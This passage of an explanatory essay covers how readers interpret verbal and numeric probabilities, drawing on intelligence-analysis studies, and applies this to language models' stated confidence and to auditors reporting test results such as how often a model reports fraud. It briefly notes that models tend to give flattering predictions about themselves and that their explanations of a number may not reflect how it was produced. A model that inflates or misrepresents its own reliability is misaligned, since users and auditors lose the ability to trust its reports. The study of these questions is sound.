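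Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. On the same questions, the probabilities the models assigned to their answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The models' text left out this information, which the software could have shown.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People also trusted an answer much less when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's token-based confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own final answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most knew too little about the subject to replace an answer they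 doubted.

The study's models are too old to show how much today's users overestimate accuracy. Long explanations could have as strong an effect now, or a stronger one, because models write more persuasively, but that is a guess. The study also matched the wording to token probabilities. Matching it to the model's stated probability, which is often a poorer guide, would probably help users less.

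In a newer study, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of eleven verbal expressions stands for and compared the answers with averages from twenty older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions as people do and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others higher probabilities than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. People's answers also vary most for that word.

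Petridis and colleagues warn that a reader may therefore underestimate a risk when a model calls it "unlikely". That follows only if the model uses "unlikely" for the same probabilities it gives when asked what the word means. To check this, the researchers gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the word stood for. The table shows the average difference between the two numbers.

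| Model | Average difference (points) | Different final numbers used in 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 12 |

The last two models did worse than always answering 50, which would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the ICD 203 terms allow, since a reader who took the midpoint of the correct official range would be off by a little under 5 points on average. So even the best models lose the difference between 70% and 73% when they put a probability into words.

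### How far the findings carry over to models

The findings about readers should apply fairly well to language models, because the people who read a model's percentages are much like those who read an analyst's. They will probably ignore definitions behind a link and judge a forecast by whether the advice it implied worked. Numbers made officials more cautious in the hostage experiment, but it is less certain that they would have this effect on a model's users. A user may think that a computer has calculated its 73%, whereas officials know that analysts are guessing.

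The findings about writers may apply less well to language models than the findings about readers. An agency can score an analyst over many years, and a consumer can ask what the analyst meant, as the State Department official asked Kent. A model will also answer such a question, but its explanation is newly generated text that may have little to do with how it produced the number. The number may reflect figures common in its training text more than any weighing of evidence. Developers also replace models often, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

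Scoring people's estimates is slow. Friedman needed nineteen groups of officials to collect about 63,000 estimates, and forecasts of real events can take months or years to resolve. A tester can ask a model thousands of questions in a day and repeat each one in a new conversation, whereas people remember their first answer and may repeat it to seem consistent. The tester can then correct the model's stated numbers with a formula fitted to similar questions, which is easier than teaching officials to be less certain. But no single formula would remove models' bias toward flattering predictions about themselves.

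The most important difference is that an auditor can rerun a model, so a subjective estimate of its conduct usually takes the place of a measurement that somebody could have made. Kent had to rely on judgment because he could not rerun 1951 a hundred times to count how often the Soviet bloc attacked Yugoslavia.

### Words, ranges and sample sizes

Suppose the auditor has measured how often a model reports fraud and must tell a manager the result. The table shows three tests that all give 73%, with approximate 95% confidence intervals that assume independent runs.

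| Reports of fraud | ICD 203 wording | Percentage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 30 runs | Likely (55–80%) | 73% | 58–89% |
| 73 of 100 runs | Likely (55–80%) | 73% | 64–82% |
| 730 of 1,000 runs | Likely (55–80%) | 73% | 70–76% |

Words alone are the weakest way to state a probability. They avoid a falsely precise second digit, but the ranges readers assigned to them overlapped the official ranges by only 32%, and officials who used words were still overconfident. Words also omit most of the information that the largest test found in numeric estimates.

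Adding the official range in brackets roughly doubles the overlap, which is the best-supported improvement for writers who have to use words. Barnes's Canadian unit used a similar method from 2004 to 2011, writing for example "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, he reported that the analysts got used to the numbers, and that the numbers drew more attention to the analysts' judgments. Steps of a tenth also avoid claiming precision to a single percentage point. But the range in brackets only defines the word. It is the same whether the estimate comes from 30 runs or 1,000, so a reader who takes it for a margin of error will be misled.

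A range that does describe the uncertainty, such as 58–89%, avoids that problem. It can also protect a forecaster's credibility, although forecasters may worry that it makes them look evasive. In earlier experiments that Collins and Mandel describe, people were given a forecast of an event that then happened. Forecasters lost less credibility if they had said "10%–30%" or "20%" than if they had said "unlikely". This evidence covers only low-probability forecasts that seemed to have been wrong.

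Giving the number with its sample size, as in "73% (22 of 30 runs)", is the most informative choice because a reader can work out the interval from it. That reason is statistical, and none of these experiments tested whether readers take sample sizes into account. Many probably don't, so the auditor should print the interval as well. Friedman and colleagues' question about waiting for more information would be a good way to test whether readers understand the sample size, because officials who do should be more willing to ask for more runs after 30 than after 1,000.

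A probability that a model states about itself isn't calculated from test runs, so it has no sample size to report. A developer who shows it to users could write "73% (the model's own estimate, not tested)". The note should appear beside the number, since most readers in Wintle and colleagues' study never opened an explanation that was one click away.
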